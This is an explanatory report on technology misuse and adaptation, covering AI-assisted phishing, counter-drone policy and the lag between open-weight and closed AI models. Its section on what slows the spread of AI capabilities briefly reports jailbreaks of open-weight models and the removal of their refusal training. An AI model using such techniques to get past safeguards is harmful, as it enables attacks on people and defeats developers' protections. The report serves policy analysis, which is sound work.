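In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, 54 per cent of people clicked a link in personalised phishing emails that AI had researched and written. Emails by human experts did equally well, while ordinary phishing emails had a click rate of 12 per cent. The 101 participants had volunteered to receive emails for a study, so real click rates are probably much lower. The comparison between AI and experts is more useful, because it suggests that criminals no longer need skilled writers.

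AI can lower the success rate that targeted fraud needs to break even. Suppose a successful fraud brings in $1,000 on average. If a criminal spends $10 worth of time on each message, one in 100 has to succeed. If AI can do the work for 10 cents, one in 10,000 is enough. Attacks that used to be profitable only against company directors can then be profitable against almost anyone.

It is unclear how much of this is already happening. Researchers at Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote about half of spam by April 2025, but only 14 per cent of emails that impersonate executives or suppliers to obtain payments. Programs that detect AI writing make mistakes, and spammers may use AI mainly to correct their English. Americans reported losing almost $2.8 billion to impersonation emails of this kind in 2024, but the fraud was a serious problem before good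 language models existed, so AI cannot be the main cause.

Music services face a similar flood. The French streaming company Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent. Fraudsters upload songs and have bots play them to collect royalties that would otherwise go to other musicians.

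If the 85 per cent figure still held, genuine listening to AI tracks would be as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams. Deezer lets people upload these tracks but labels them and leaves them out of its recommendations. As with email, the volume of unwanted material is a poor guide to how much of it reaches people.

### Usable inboxes and what they cost

Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware. Google has an interest in making that claim, but the Storm experiment supports it. Only about one in 15,000 of the pharmacy messages sent to the researchers' Gmail test accounts reached the inbox. Email stayed useful even though spammers never stopped sending, probably mostly because of filtering, since McColo's closure and the 2003 law did much less. Filters have been less successful against fraud aimed at particular people, which can succeed even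 if only one message in thousands gets through.

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the shops they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Losses were therefore about $100 for each dollar of revenue, and would be higher if they included other countries. Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, reported that the costs include wasted time, filtering services and mail servers with more than five times the capacity they would otherwise need. The total is sensitive to how one values the few seconds it takes to delete a message, but even if it were ten times too high, losses would still be about ten times revenue.

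Spam filters sometimes block genuine mail. If a filter wrongly blocks one good message in 1,000, someone who receives 30 good messages a day loses about 11 a year, and one of them might be a job offer. Graham noticed that better filters make this problem worse in one respect, because people stop checking a junk folder that almost never contains anything real.

Filtering also favours large companies, which see more spam and can spread the cost over more users. Reiley and Rao (2012) say in an earlier version of *The Economics of Spam* that this helped concentrate email among a few providers. People can still run their own mail servers, but they have little chance of appeal if Google or Microsoft treats their messages as spam. The 2024 rules for bulk senders were stricter than American law, and no legislature voted on them.

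Phone and identity checks make it harder to speak anonymously, which matters most to people such as dissidents and victims of abuse. They also create collections of documents worth stealing. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had attacked a company handling its customer support and may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of the users had submitted them to prove their age.

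## Cheap drones, 2013 to today

A drone is harder to get rid of safely than a spam message, because the drone has to come down somewhere, possibly on the people it was threatening.

Hobbyists flew radio-controlled aircraft for decades before drones, but flying them took practice, and few carried a useful camera. Smartphones created a huge market for small cameras, motion sensors, satellite positioning chips and light batteries. With these parts, software could correct a drone's balance many times a second, so a beginner could hold one still in a breeze. In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI started selling the Phantom, which came ready to fly for about $700.

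Farmers, film crews, roof inspectors and fire brigades soon came to rely on drones. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 837,513 drone registrations as of November 2025, more than half of them commercial. A ban would have harmed all of these users. It would also have been hard to enforce, because hobbyists can build a drone from parts that have many other uses. Most governments therefore let almost anyone own a drone, but regulated where and how people flew.

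### From Mosul to Ukraine

The Islamic State was the first armed group to use consumer drones on a large scale. In October 2016, one of its drones exploded and killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq who had taken it away to examine it. During the battle for Mosul, its drones dropped small bombs on Iraqi troops and filmed the explosions for propaganda. Hammes reports that the group flew 70 missions in one 24-hour period in 2017 and almost stopped Iraqi forces from moving, and that Iraqi small-arms fire had little effect. The group's use of consumer drones fits Cronin's theory that violent groups mostly adapt technology that is already common. The attacks declined later in 2017. Coalition forces had brought in jammers by then, but the group had also lost Mosul and its workshops there.

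Criminals mostly use drones to carry things. Prisons in England and Wales recorded 1,712 drone incidents in the year to March 2025, 43 per cent more than the year before. American prisons also report growing numbers of drone deliveries of drugs, phones and weapons. Mexican cartels have also used drones to bomb rivals, soldiers and villages. Mexico's army counted five such attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first eight months of 2023.

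In Ukraine both armies use small drones by the million, and Ukrainian officials attribute most casualties at the front to them. Around the city of Kherson, Russian operators have used them to hunt individual civilians. A UN commission reported in 2025 that these attacks had killed almost 150 people in less than a year. Russia also sends larger drones, based on the Iranian Shahed, to crash into cities and power stations hundreds of kilometres away.

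Drone attacks outside war zones and cartel territory have been rare. In June 2026 the FBI made five arrests and said it had foiled a plot to set off explosions with drones around a martial arts event at the White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI reports over 300 drone incursions during World Cup matches*.

### Airports that closed without finding a drone

Just before Christmas 2018, reports of drones closed London's Gatwick Airport for 30 hours and disrupted about 1,000 flights. Sussex Police investigated 129 sightings, 109 of them from credible witnesses such as a pilot and airport police, and concluded that at least two drones had been there. By September 2019 the police had no leads left, according to *Gatwick drone inquiry has ‘no lines of inquiry’ left to pursue* (Thompson, 2019).

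The police never found a culprit or a drone, and no confirmed photograph of the drone has appeared. They arrested a local couple who had nothing to do with it, and later paid them £200,000. The many sightings by airport staff are good evidence that people saw something in the sky, but weaker evidence of what it was, because people at Gatwick were by then looking for drones and the police were flying some of their own.

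Much the same happened on a larger scale in autumn 2025. On 9 September about 23 drones entered Polish airspace, and Poland blamed Russia. Those drones were certainly real, since some had crashed or lay in pieces the next day. On 22 September a reported drone sighting stopped flights at Copenhagen Airport for four hours, and at least 109 were cancelled. Danish police said the next day that a skilled pilot had flown two or three large drones over the airport, according to the Associated Press' *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours* (2025).

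Nine months later the police closed the case without a suspect. They could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had been at the airport, according to *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026). Denmark's armed forces, however, concluded from soldiers' reports and technical data that drones had flown over military sites in the month of the shutdown. Oslo's airport had closed on the same night as Copenhagen's, and Norwegian police also dropped their investigation without knowing whether there had been a drone.

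*Fact-checking Europe's 'drone problem'* (Paternoster and Schumann, 2025) found that drone disruptions at European airports had quadrupled since January 2024. Belgium alone had ten in eight days in November 2025. But official counts of drones near airports rose much less, from 141 to 192 in Germany and from 92 to 107 in Denmark. This suggests that airports had become quicker to close, though the drone flights may also have become more disruptive.

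The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, mapped 144 suspected drone sightings from 2024 to 2026 and judged it "highly likely" that Russia had run a drone campaign over Europe. It noted that ships from Russia's "shadow fleet", which helps Moscow evade sanctions, were nearby during several incidents. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, the IISS accepts that some sightings were not of Russian drones, or of drones at all, but argues that mistakes and hobbyists cannot explain the whole pattern.

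The evidence from ships is hard to interpret because the waters around Denmark are busy and such a ship may be close by on many nights. The test is whether sightings were more common when one was near. The Dutch newspaper Trouw examined about 60 reports from August to November 2025 and found only four with confirmed Russian drones, all in Poland, Romania and Moldova, according to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025). Russia probably flew drones over some sites farther west, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the airport closures.

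Luxembourg's only airport closed for several hours on 18 September 2026, according to Meduza's *Luxembourg’s only airport halted flights for hours after ‘unauthorized drones’ were detected* (2026). Two months later, a government analysis could not establish whether suspicious drones had been there, Marques reported in *Alerte aux drones* (2026).

### Number plates and no-fly software

Registration gives a drone's owner a number, much like a car's number plate. The number helps only if someone can read it, so since March 2024 the FAA has enforced a rule called remote identification. Most drones must broadcast by radio their identity, their position, and the position of either the pilot or the take-off point. A nearby police officer can then go and talk to the pilot.

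The broadcast signal does not reach far, and a criminal can fly a drone without it. ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, used these broadcasts to study flights near airports and found that many were too short for anyone to intervene. Many pilots also flew too high or without permission, according to Flying's *Drone ‘Hot Spots’ May Create Elevated Risk for Midair Collisions*.

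Until recently, drone pilots who broke the rules faced little risk of a fine. The FAA announced fines for 18 flights that broke the rules between 2023 and 2025. Over those three years it received more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, or about 200 reports for every fine, though many of the reports were probably mistaken. In 2026 the agency began to require legal action against pilots who endanger the public or enter restricted airspace.

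DJI also built a safeguard called geofencing into its drones. The drone compared its position with a map of no-fly zones and would not fly into them (Fortune, 2015). This was a promising choke point because DJI made most of the world's consumer drones. Like the secure defaults in Windows, geofencing required no effort from the user.

But DJI had introduced geofencing voluntarily and could withdraw it. The company replaced most no-fly zones with warnings in parts of Europe from January 2024 and in the United States from 13 January 2025. DJI (2025) argued that official maps and remote identification now existed, and that pilots should bear final responsibility. Under geofencing, the company also had to process requests from people with permission to fly in the zones, such as firefighters. Experts quoted in The Watch's *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports* want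 regulators to make geofencing compulsory for all manufacturers.

The airport reports do not show that the change did much harm. The FAA received 411 reports in the first quarter of 2025, about 25% more than a year earlier, but only 320 in the first quarter of 2026. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) reports that the number then rose to 601, but this was the usual warm-weather increase, and the second quarter of 2025 had 617. The FAA received 304 reports in the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with 382 in the fourth quarter of 2019.

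These figures are a poor test of geofencing. Pilots of passenger jets can easily mistake a balloon or a bird for a drone. In June 2026 a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet near New York, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft. A wave of supposed drone sightings over New Jersey in late 2024 may also have made people more likely to report drones just as DJI dropped its geofenced zones.

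On 9 January 2025, a small consumer drone hit a plane that was dropping water on the Los Angeles wildfires, according to the U.S. Forest Service. DJI changed its software in the United States four days later, so the change cannot have caused the collision.

### Detecting and stopping a drone

Drones can be hard to detect by radar because they fly low and slowly and can look like birds. Radio receivers can pick up the signals between a drone and its controller, and sometimes locate the pilot. Cameras and microphones help at short range. The American government warned in 2020 that the FAA had seen large differences between the advertised and actual performance of detection equipment.

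Once police have detected a drone, the simplest response is to find its pilot. Before the 2026 World Cup, the FBI had detected more than 1,400 illegal drones at major events but used technical means against them only about 175 times, according to Autonomy Global's *FIFA's World Cup Will Be America's Biggest Counter‑UAS Stress Test*. Officers dealt with most of the others on the ground. At the Super Bowl, police drones let agents see a suspected pilot within about a minute and distinguish a hobbyist filming the sunset from someone studying the stadium's defences.

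Jamming drowns out a drone's radio link or the satellite signals it uses to navigate. A consumer drone that loses its link will usually land or fly back to where it took off. But a jammer can also disrupt other devices on the same frequencies, which may include phones and emergency radios.

Both armies in Ukraine jammed each other's drones so heavily that they looked for ways to do without radio. Some drones now trail a very thin glass fibre that carries the pilot's commands and the video, which leaves no radio signal to jam or detect. The fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range. Others use software that recognises a target in the camera image and steers the last stretch without a pilot, so jamming the radio link at that point has no effect. Defenders then need radar, cameras or microphones to find the drone, and a physical way to stop it.

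Nets are cheap and work no matter how the drone is guided. Ukraine has hung them over many kilometres of supply roads, and some prisons use them over exercise yards. But nets can tear, and nobody can cover a whole city with them. Guns work at short range, but the bullets and the drone both fall to the ground. Danish officials gave this as a reason for not shooting at drones over Copenhagen Airport, which was full of passengers and planes.

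Defenders can extend their reach with an interceptor drone, which can chase an attacking drone and ram it or catch it in a net. A net is usually better above a crowd because it can keep the captured drone from falling.

### What an interception costs

Estimates of the price of a Shahed-type drone mostly range from $20,000 to $50,000. US Army budget documents put the newest Patriot air defence missile at about $4 million, and Ukrainian interceptor drones sell for around $2,500. Suppose that the attacking drone costs $35,000, that every missile hits, and that half of the interceptor drones miss:

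| Defence | Price of each | Number needed per attacking drone | Total cost | Cost to the defender per $1 the attacker spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4,000,000 | 1 | $4,000,000 | $114 |
| Interceptor drone | $2,500 | 2 | $5,000 | $0.14 |

Interceptors shift the cost advantage to the defender even if they often miss. At $2,500 each, they cost less than the $35,000 drones they destroy as long as more than one in 14 hits (2,500 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 0.07). They lose that advantage against the small drones that soldiers fly at the front. Many of these cost about $500, so using two interceptors against one would cost ten times as much as the drone. Nets, guns and jammers make more sense against small drones because defenders can reuse them.

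The comparison leaves out radar and crews, which the defender needs in both cases, and the value of what the defence protects. Firing a $4 million missile is reasonable if the drone would otherwise destroy a $20 million transformer. The greater difficulty is the shortage of missiles, since the manufacturer delivered only about 600 of this type in 2025.

The German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reports that Ukraine's interception rate fell from 90.1 per cent in June 2026 to 86.8 per cent in July, which led to 160 additional hits. The share of drones that got through rose by a third, from 9.9 to 13.2 per cent. Dividing the 160 additional hits by the fall of 3.3 percentage points gives about 4,800 attacking drones in July, eight times the number of missiles delivered in a year.

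The foundation attributes this mainly to newer Russian jet-powered drones, which fly about three times as fast as the older ones. An interceptor that easily catches a propeller-driven drone may be too slow to catch a jet. Faster interceptors will cost more, but jet drones also cost more than propeller-driven ones, so the offence-defence balance could shift again either way.

### Why American police could not act

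Until the end of 2025, an American police officer who brought down a dangerous drone risked breaking federal law. A joint advisory by the FAA, DOJ, FCC and DHS (2020) listed the laws that could apply. A drone legally counts as an aircraft, so destroying one could violate the Aircraft Sabotage Act. Seizing control of it could count as aircraft piracy or computer crime, and jamming could violate laws that protect radio and satellite signals. Even listening to a drone's signals could be illegal wiretapping. Congress had exempted only four federal departments, and only for protecting certain sites.

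The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, extended these powers to state and local police and prison staff. The rules followed in July 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes them. Officers can qualify to detect drones through an online course, but need two weeks of residential training before they may disable one. They may act only against a credible threat, must respond proportionately, and must alert the FAA within five minutes of switching on equipment that can disable a drone.

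By 1 July the FBI had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, so most of them cannot use the new powers in practice. The powers expire at the end of 2031, according to the FCC (2026), the American communications regulator.

The law on jamming is still unsettled. The FCC gave police permission to use approved equipment for 180 days from 2 July 2026, and ruled that officers acting under the new law share the federal government's immunity. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, replied that Congress had not exempted local police from the ban on jamming. It asked for a monitored trial first, and for police to coordinate with phone companies before jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

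### The World Cup

The World Cup in June and July 2026 was the first big test. The FAA imposed nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions around stadiums, hotels and training grounds. Federal agencies detected almost 1,600 drones in restricted airspace across the 11 American host cities, about four per city per day, and seized more than 700. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, said the bureau made no distinction between nuisances and criminals: "If you're in the space, we're going to take you down" (quoted in Route Fifty's *How the World Cup became a ‘forcing function’ for drone security* (2026)).

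The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026) credits the World Cup counter-drone operation with protecting millions of fans. No drone attack occurred, but attacks on sports events are so rare that there would probably have been none without the operation. The number of seizures is a poor measure of danger because high-risk unauthorised flying was a small part of the total, as The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026) points out. The operation does show that police can find and remove many drones, most of them probably flown by careless people.

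Host cities and states received $250 million in federal grants for counter-drone equipment for the 2026 World Cup. That is more than $350,000 per seized drone, though they keep the equipment. Kansas City's police received $14 million for sensors and jamming guns. By about the first week of the tournament, the authorities there had detected 22 drones and seized 16, according to Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026). Whether the spending pays off depends on what happens after the tournament. CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* warned that the country could end up having in effect rented a defence for six weeks.

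### Foreign-made drones and European plans

In December 2025 the FCC stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones for sale in the United States, citing national security and the need for a domestic industry. Existing models remain legal. Chinese companies dominate the market for both drones and parts, and it is unclear how American firms will replace them soon, according to ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States*. In July 2026 the FCC considered limits on parts from blacklisted companies, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported.

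This restriction might reduce spying through Chinese software or dependence on a rival in wartime. It does little about most of the harm in this history, because an American drone can hit a plane or deliver drugs to a prison just as well as a Chinese one.

The European Union plans a network of sensors and defences against drones, which politicians first called a "drone wall". The European Commission wants it partly working by the end of 2026 and fully working by the end of 2027. Several countries have given their police or armed forces more power to bring drones down. Responsibility is often split between authorities, and Lieutenant General Jonny Lindfors, Sweden's military representative to NATO, told the Associated Press that this makes it hard to see the whole threat (Burrows (2026), in *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe*). Internet Policy Review's *Europe wants the sky full of drones*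 notes that the EU also wants many more civilian drones for deliveries and emergencies. That would make hostile drones harder to pick out, unless the lawful ones reliably identify themselves.

### What works in war and in peacetime

The best evidence on drone defences comes from Ukraine, where attacks are frequent enough to count. Ukraine reports shooting down almost nine in ten long-range drones, which is an achievement even if a country at war has reasons to present its figures favourably. Interceptor drones have made this affordable. But airports cannot accept falling wreckage and jammed phones as soldiers can, and they more often have to consider that the pilot may be a teenager.

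Finding the pilot has the strongest record of any peacetime response to illegal drone flights. It works because most illegal flyers are careless rather than hostile, and it would do little against someone who had planned an attack and left. Prisons can fit nets and secure windows, which should help against any kind of drone a gang uses, though good evaluations are lacking. No one has shown that remote identification or geofencing reduced collisions or attacks, but both are still worth having because they are cheap and let police concentrate on the drones that don't comply.

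Airports may gain most from better detection. Closing a runway is sensible if a drone is there, but it also gives a hostile state or a prankster an easy way to disrupt thousands of journeys. Sensors that could quickly identify false alarms would prevent some of this disruption without anyone having to shoot down a drone.

### The burden on lawful flyers and bystanders

Most drone pilots do nothing wrong, but restrictions affect them too. Pilots obtained 688,716 authorisations to fly in controlled American airspace between January and November 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace. They lose work when authorities impose a no-fly zone at short notice, and Denmark banned all civilian drone flights for a week around an EU summit in autumn 2025. American police and fire departments that bought Chinese drones because they were cheap and good may have to pay more for replacements.

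Remote identification also lets anyone nearby with a suitable phone app see where the pilot is standing, which could endanger a journalist filming a violent crowd or a woman working alone. Police receivers can collect similar information about people who have done nothing wrong. The American rules limit how long agencies may keep such data and forbid them to use the new powers solely to interfere with people exercising their right to free speech.

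## How quickly AI capabilities spread, 2023 to 2026

A company that publishes an AI model only has to upload it once, while a drone maker has to build and ship every drone. People can use *closed* models, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through a service that the developer controls. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an *open-weight* model and run or alter the model on their own machines.

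The timeline of important open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Early open-weight models were far behind closed ones. Llama 2, released in July 2023, scored 39.9 on a combination of four tests, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. In December 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

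### Costs at the frontier and behind it

Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, keep getting more expensive to train. But once a developer has reached a given level of capability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that policymakers should distinguish between these two trends. Chip export controls can plausibly limit who trains frontier models, since that may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. They are much less useful for stopping terrorists from getting a model that can help a novice attack a power grid, because within a few years such a model may run on a handful of chips in a basement.

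Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. At first the authorities could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

Available figures support the claim that AI capabilities are getting cheaper. According to *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. The UK's AI Security Institute compared prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On the tasks both solved every time, Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28, about 45 times less.

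That ratio exaggerates the general fall in cost. It leaves out the tasks on which DeepSeek sometimes failed, and an advertised price can be well above or below the computing cost. Another open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only about 2.5 times cheaper than the closed model it matched.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by helping power companies improve their security or by stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic.

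Suppose a closed model that can plan a dangerous attack appears in April, and an open-weight model can do the same by September. Defenders then have a buffer of five months. Delaying the open release until December would extend it to eight months. So would tests in January that clearly showed the capability was coming, since defenders could start preparing then. With the delay, however, defenders could use the closed model for all eight months, whereas with the tests they would have only a warning until April.

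Toner offers this as an alternative to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep models that could help cause catastrophes from spreading at all. She expects such controls would become more invasive and less effective as costs fell, but supports short delays.

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave defenders a buffer of this kind. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could also build complete attacks on its own. By that measure, the buffer lasted about five months. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they cite an American government assessment that also ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking.

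GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up with Mythos Preview on Epoch's index of hacking ability, scoring 160 to Mythos Preview's 165. For someone defending a hospital, whether a model can build a working attack probably matters more than a five-point difference.

### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the lag between closed and open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points on an index that combines many tests. The first publicly available closed model to score at least that high was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier.

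When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It grew over the following month because the lag increases by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Its index score fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some scores on this index are based on only a few tests.

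Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses another measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete. These are the main estimates since 2025:

| Measured by | Period | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Average, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
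| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

The gap shows no clear trend towards zero. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a line through one index and projected that the gap would close on 3 December. Raschka, using a different index, measured a gap of 93 days on that same day.

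### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch's scores are estimates, so its researchers recalculate them many times from random samples of the test results. For the general index, they count an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. This lenient rule gives the average lag of four months for early 2026. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the lag is six months.

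The estimated lag also depends on the dates used. AISI compared release dates, while Barry counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for some time. GLM-5.3's lag would have been shorter if measured at its release. The closed models in AISI's comparison also dated from February 2026 or earlier, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a large jump in hacking ability that April. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match that jump.

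Public tests probably overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds that these models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Epoch suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to do well on public tests.

The gap is also larger on long tasks. In one AISI exercise, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind on this exercise, compared with four months on short tasks. The network had no active defenders, so the exercise is weak evidence about attacks on a well-protected company. Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and analysing data. Open-weight models struggled even with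 the well-defined tasks, which the best closed models handled fairly well.

An average score can also hide a particular weakness or strength. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. On Raschka's general index, the same model was only 95 days behind at release.

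Although some errors make open-weight models look too good, AISI made no special effort to get the best results from them, so a determined attacker might do somewhat better.

### What still slows the spread

Large models are easy to download but hard to run. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. A high-end gaming card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take roughly 44 cards. Criminals can rent computers instead, but the cost limits how many copies they can run at once.

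Computing power also affects who can catch up with the frontier. The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. This limit is loosening, because the amount of capacity added doubles every nine months.

Developers also keep some models private, so the true frontier is ahead of the models in these comparisons, and defenders with access to it may have a longer lead than the measured one. Keeping a model private also makes it harder for others to train weaker models on its answers, a technique called *distillation*. A White House official has accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale.

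A company that hosts a closed model can monitor requests, block dangerous ones and ban users. None of these safeguards works reliably for open-weight models, and users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

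Developers of open-weight models can still choose what to release and when. Z.ai temporarily withheld GLM-5.3's weights on safety grounds. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given that reason, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

Moonshot tried to weaken the model itself by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

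| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But it took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, probably because general programming skill is also useful for hacking. An attacker could get better results by switching to DeepSeek's model, which is a case of displacement. The method would be more effective if every leading open developer used it, and perhaps in fields where dangerous knowledge overlaps less with ordinary skills.

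### How long earlier responses took

Earlier societies usually took years or decades to respond to a dangerous technology, but the length of the interval depends heavily on where one starts and stops counting:

| Technology | One choice of dates | Interval | Another choice | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | Nobel's patent (1867) to Britain's law against criminal possession (1883) | 16 years | Start of the Fenian bombing campaigns (1881) to the same law | 2 years |
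| Cars | 15 million American vehicles (1923) to the federal safety laws (1966) | 43 years | 8,000 vehicles (1900) to the same laws | 66 years |
| Malware | Morris worm (1988) to the Windows update that pressed users to accept automatic patches (2004) | 16 years | The same worm to the agreement to set up CERT | 12 days |

Each of these choices is defensible. Counting from the 1867 patent makes Parliament look slower than it was, because there were hardly any bombers then and little reason to pass a law against them. CERT was a quick response to the Morris worm, but it did not protect ordinary users, most of whom were not yet online. The end point for cars is just as debatable, since cities had adopted traffic rules long before 1966 and most Americans still did not wear seat belts in 1984.

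For AI, too, the elapsed time depends on the starting point. It is almost four years so far counting from LLaMA's release in February 2023, and eight months counting from Mythos Preview.

These intervals run from a technology's appearance or spread to society's response, and people often died in the meantime. An adaptation buffer instead ends when the capability becomes widely available, whether or not anyone has responded. Dynamite and cars had almost no buffer because their makers sold them to the public from the start. Public-key cryptography had a buffer of a few years between its secret discovery at GCHQ and its publication in America, but the secrecy kept outsiders from preparing for it.

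The figures of 16 years for dynamite and five months for AI therefore don't establish that AI spreads about 40 times as fast. They do show that responses as slow as the earlier ones would mostly come after an AI capability had spread. Whether that would prevent societies from adapting also depends on how much harm the capability can do.

### Availability is not adoption

A capability can be available to everyone long before most people use it. Cars were on sale in 1900, but Americans did not have 15 million of them registered until 1923. Companies that want to use AI have to find suitable tasks, check the results and change how their staff work. When Epoch tested models on its own work, even the best closed models could not reliably meet its standards, so many employers have good reason to move slowly.

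The gap between availability and adoption tends to favour attackers. One gang with a downloaded model can attack thousands of organisations, but each organisation has to adopt its own defence unless a supplier can do it for all of them. Microsoft did this when it turned on the Windows firewall by default.

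## Whether the earlier cases are a guide to advanced AI

Societies adapted to cars and computer worms after the harm had begun. Whether they can do the same with AI depends on how closely AI resembles those technologies, and people who work on AI policy disagree sharply about that.

### Four positions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will resemble earlier technologies. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed daily life enormously, but over decades. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before they gained much from it.

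Narayanan and Kapoor expect attempts to make models refuse harmful work to fail against determined criminals, because whether a task is harmful depends on context that the model lacks. A request to write an email that persuades an accountant to click a link looks the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They would therefore put defences downstream of the model, in spam filters, browsers and staff training, or in checks on who buys dangerous biological materials. They call this approach resilience, and it largely overlaps with adaptation. They prefer it to restricting powerful models to a few organisations, because a single theft or technical breakthrough could defeat that policy.

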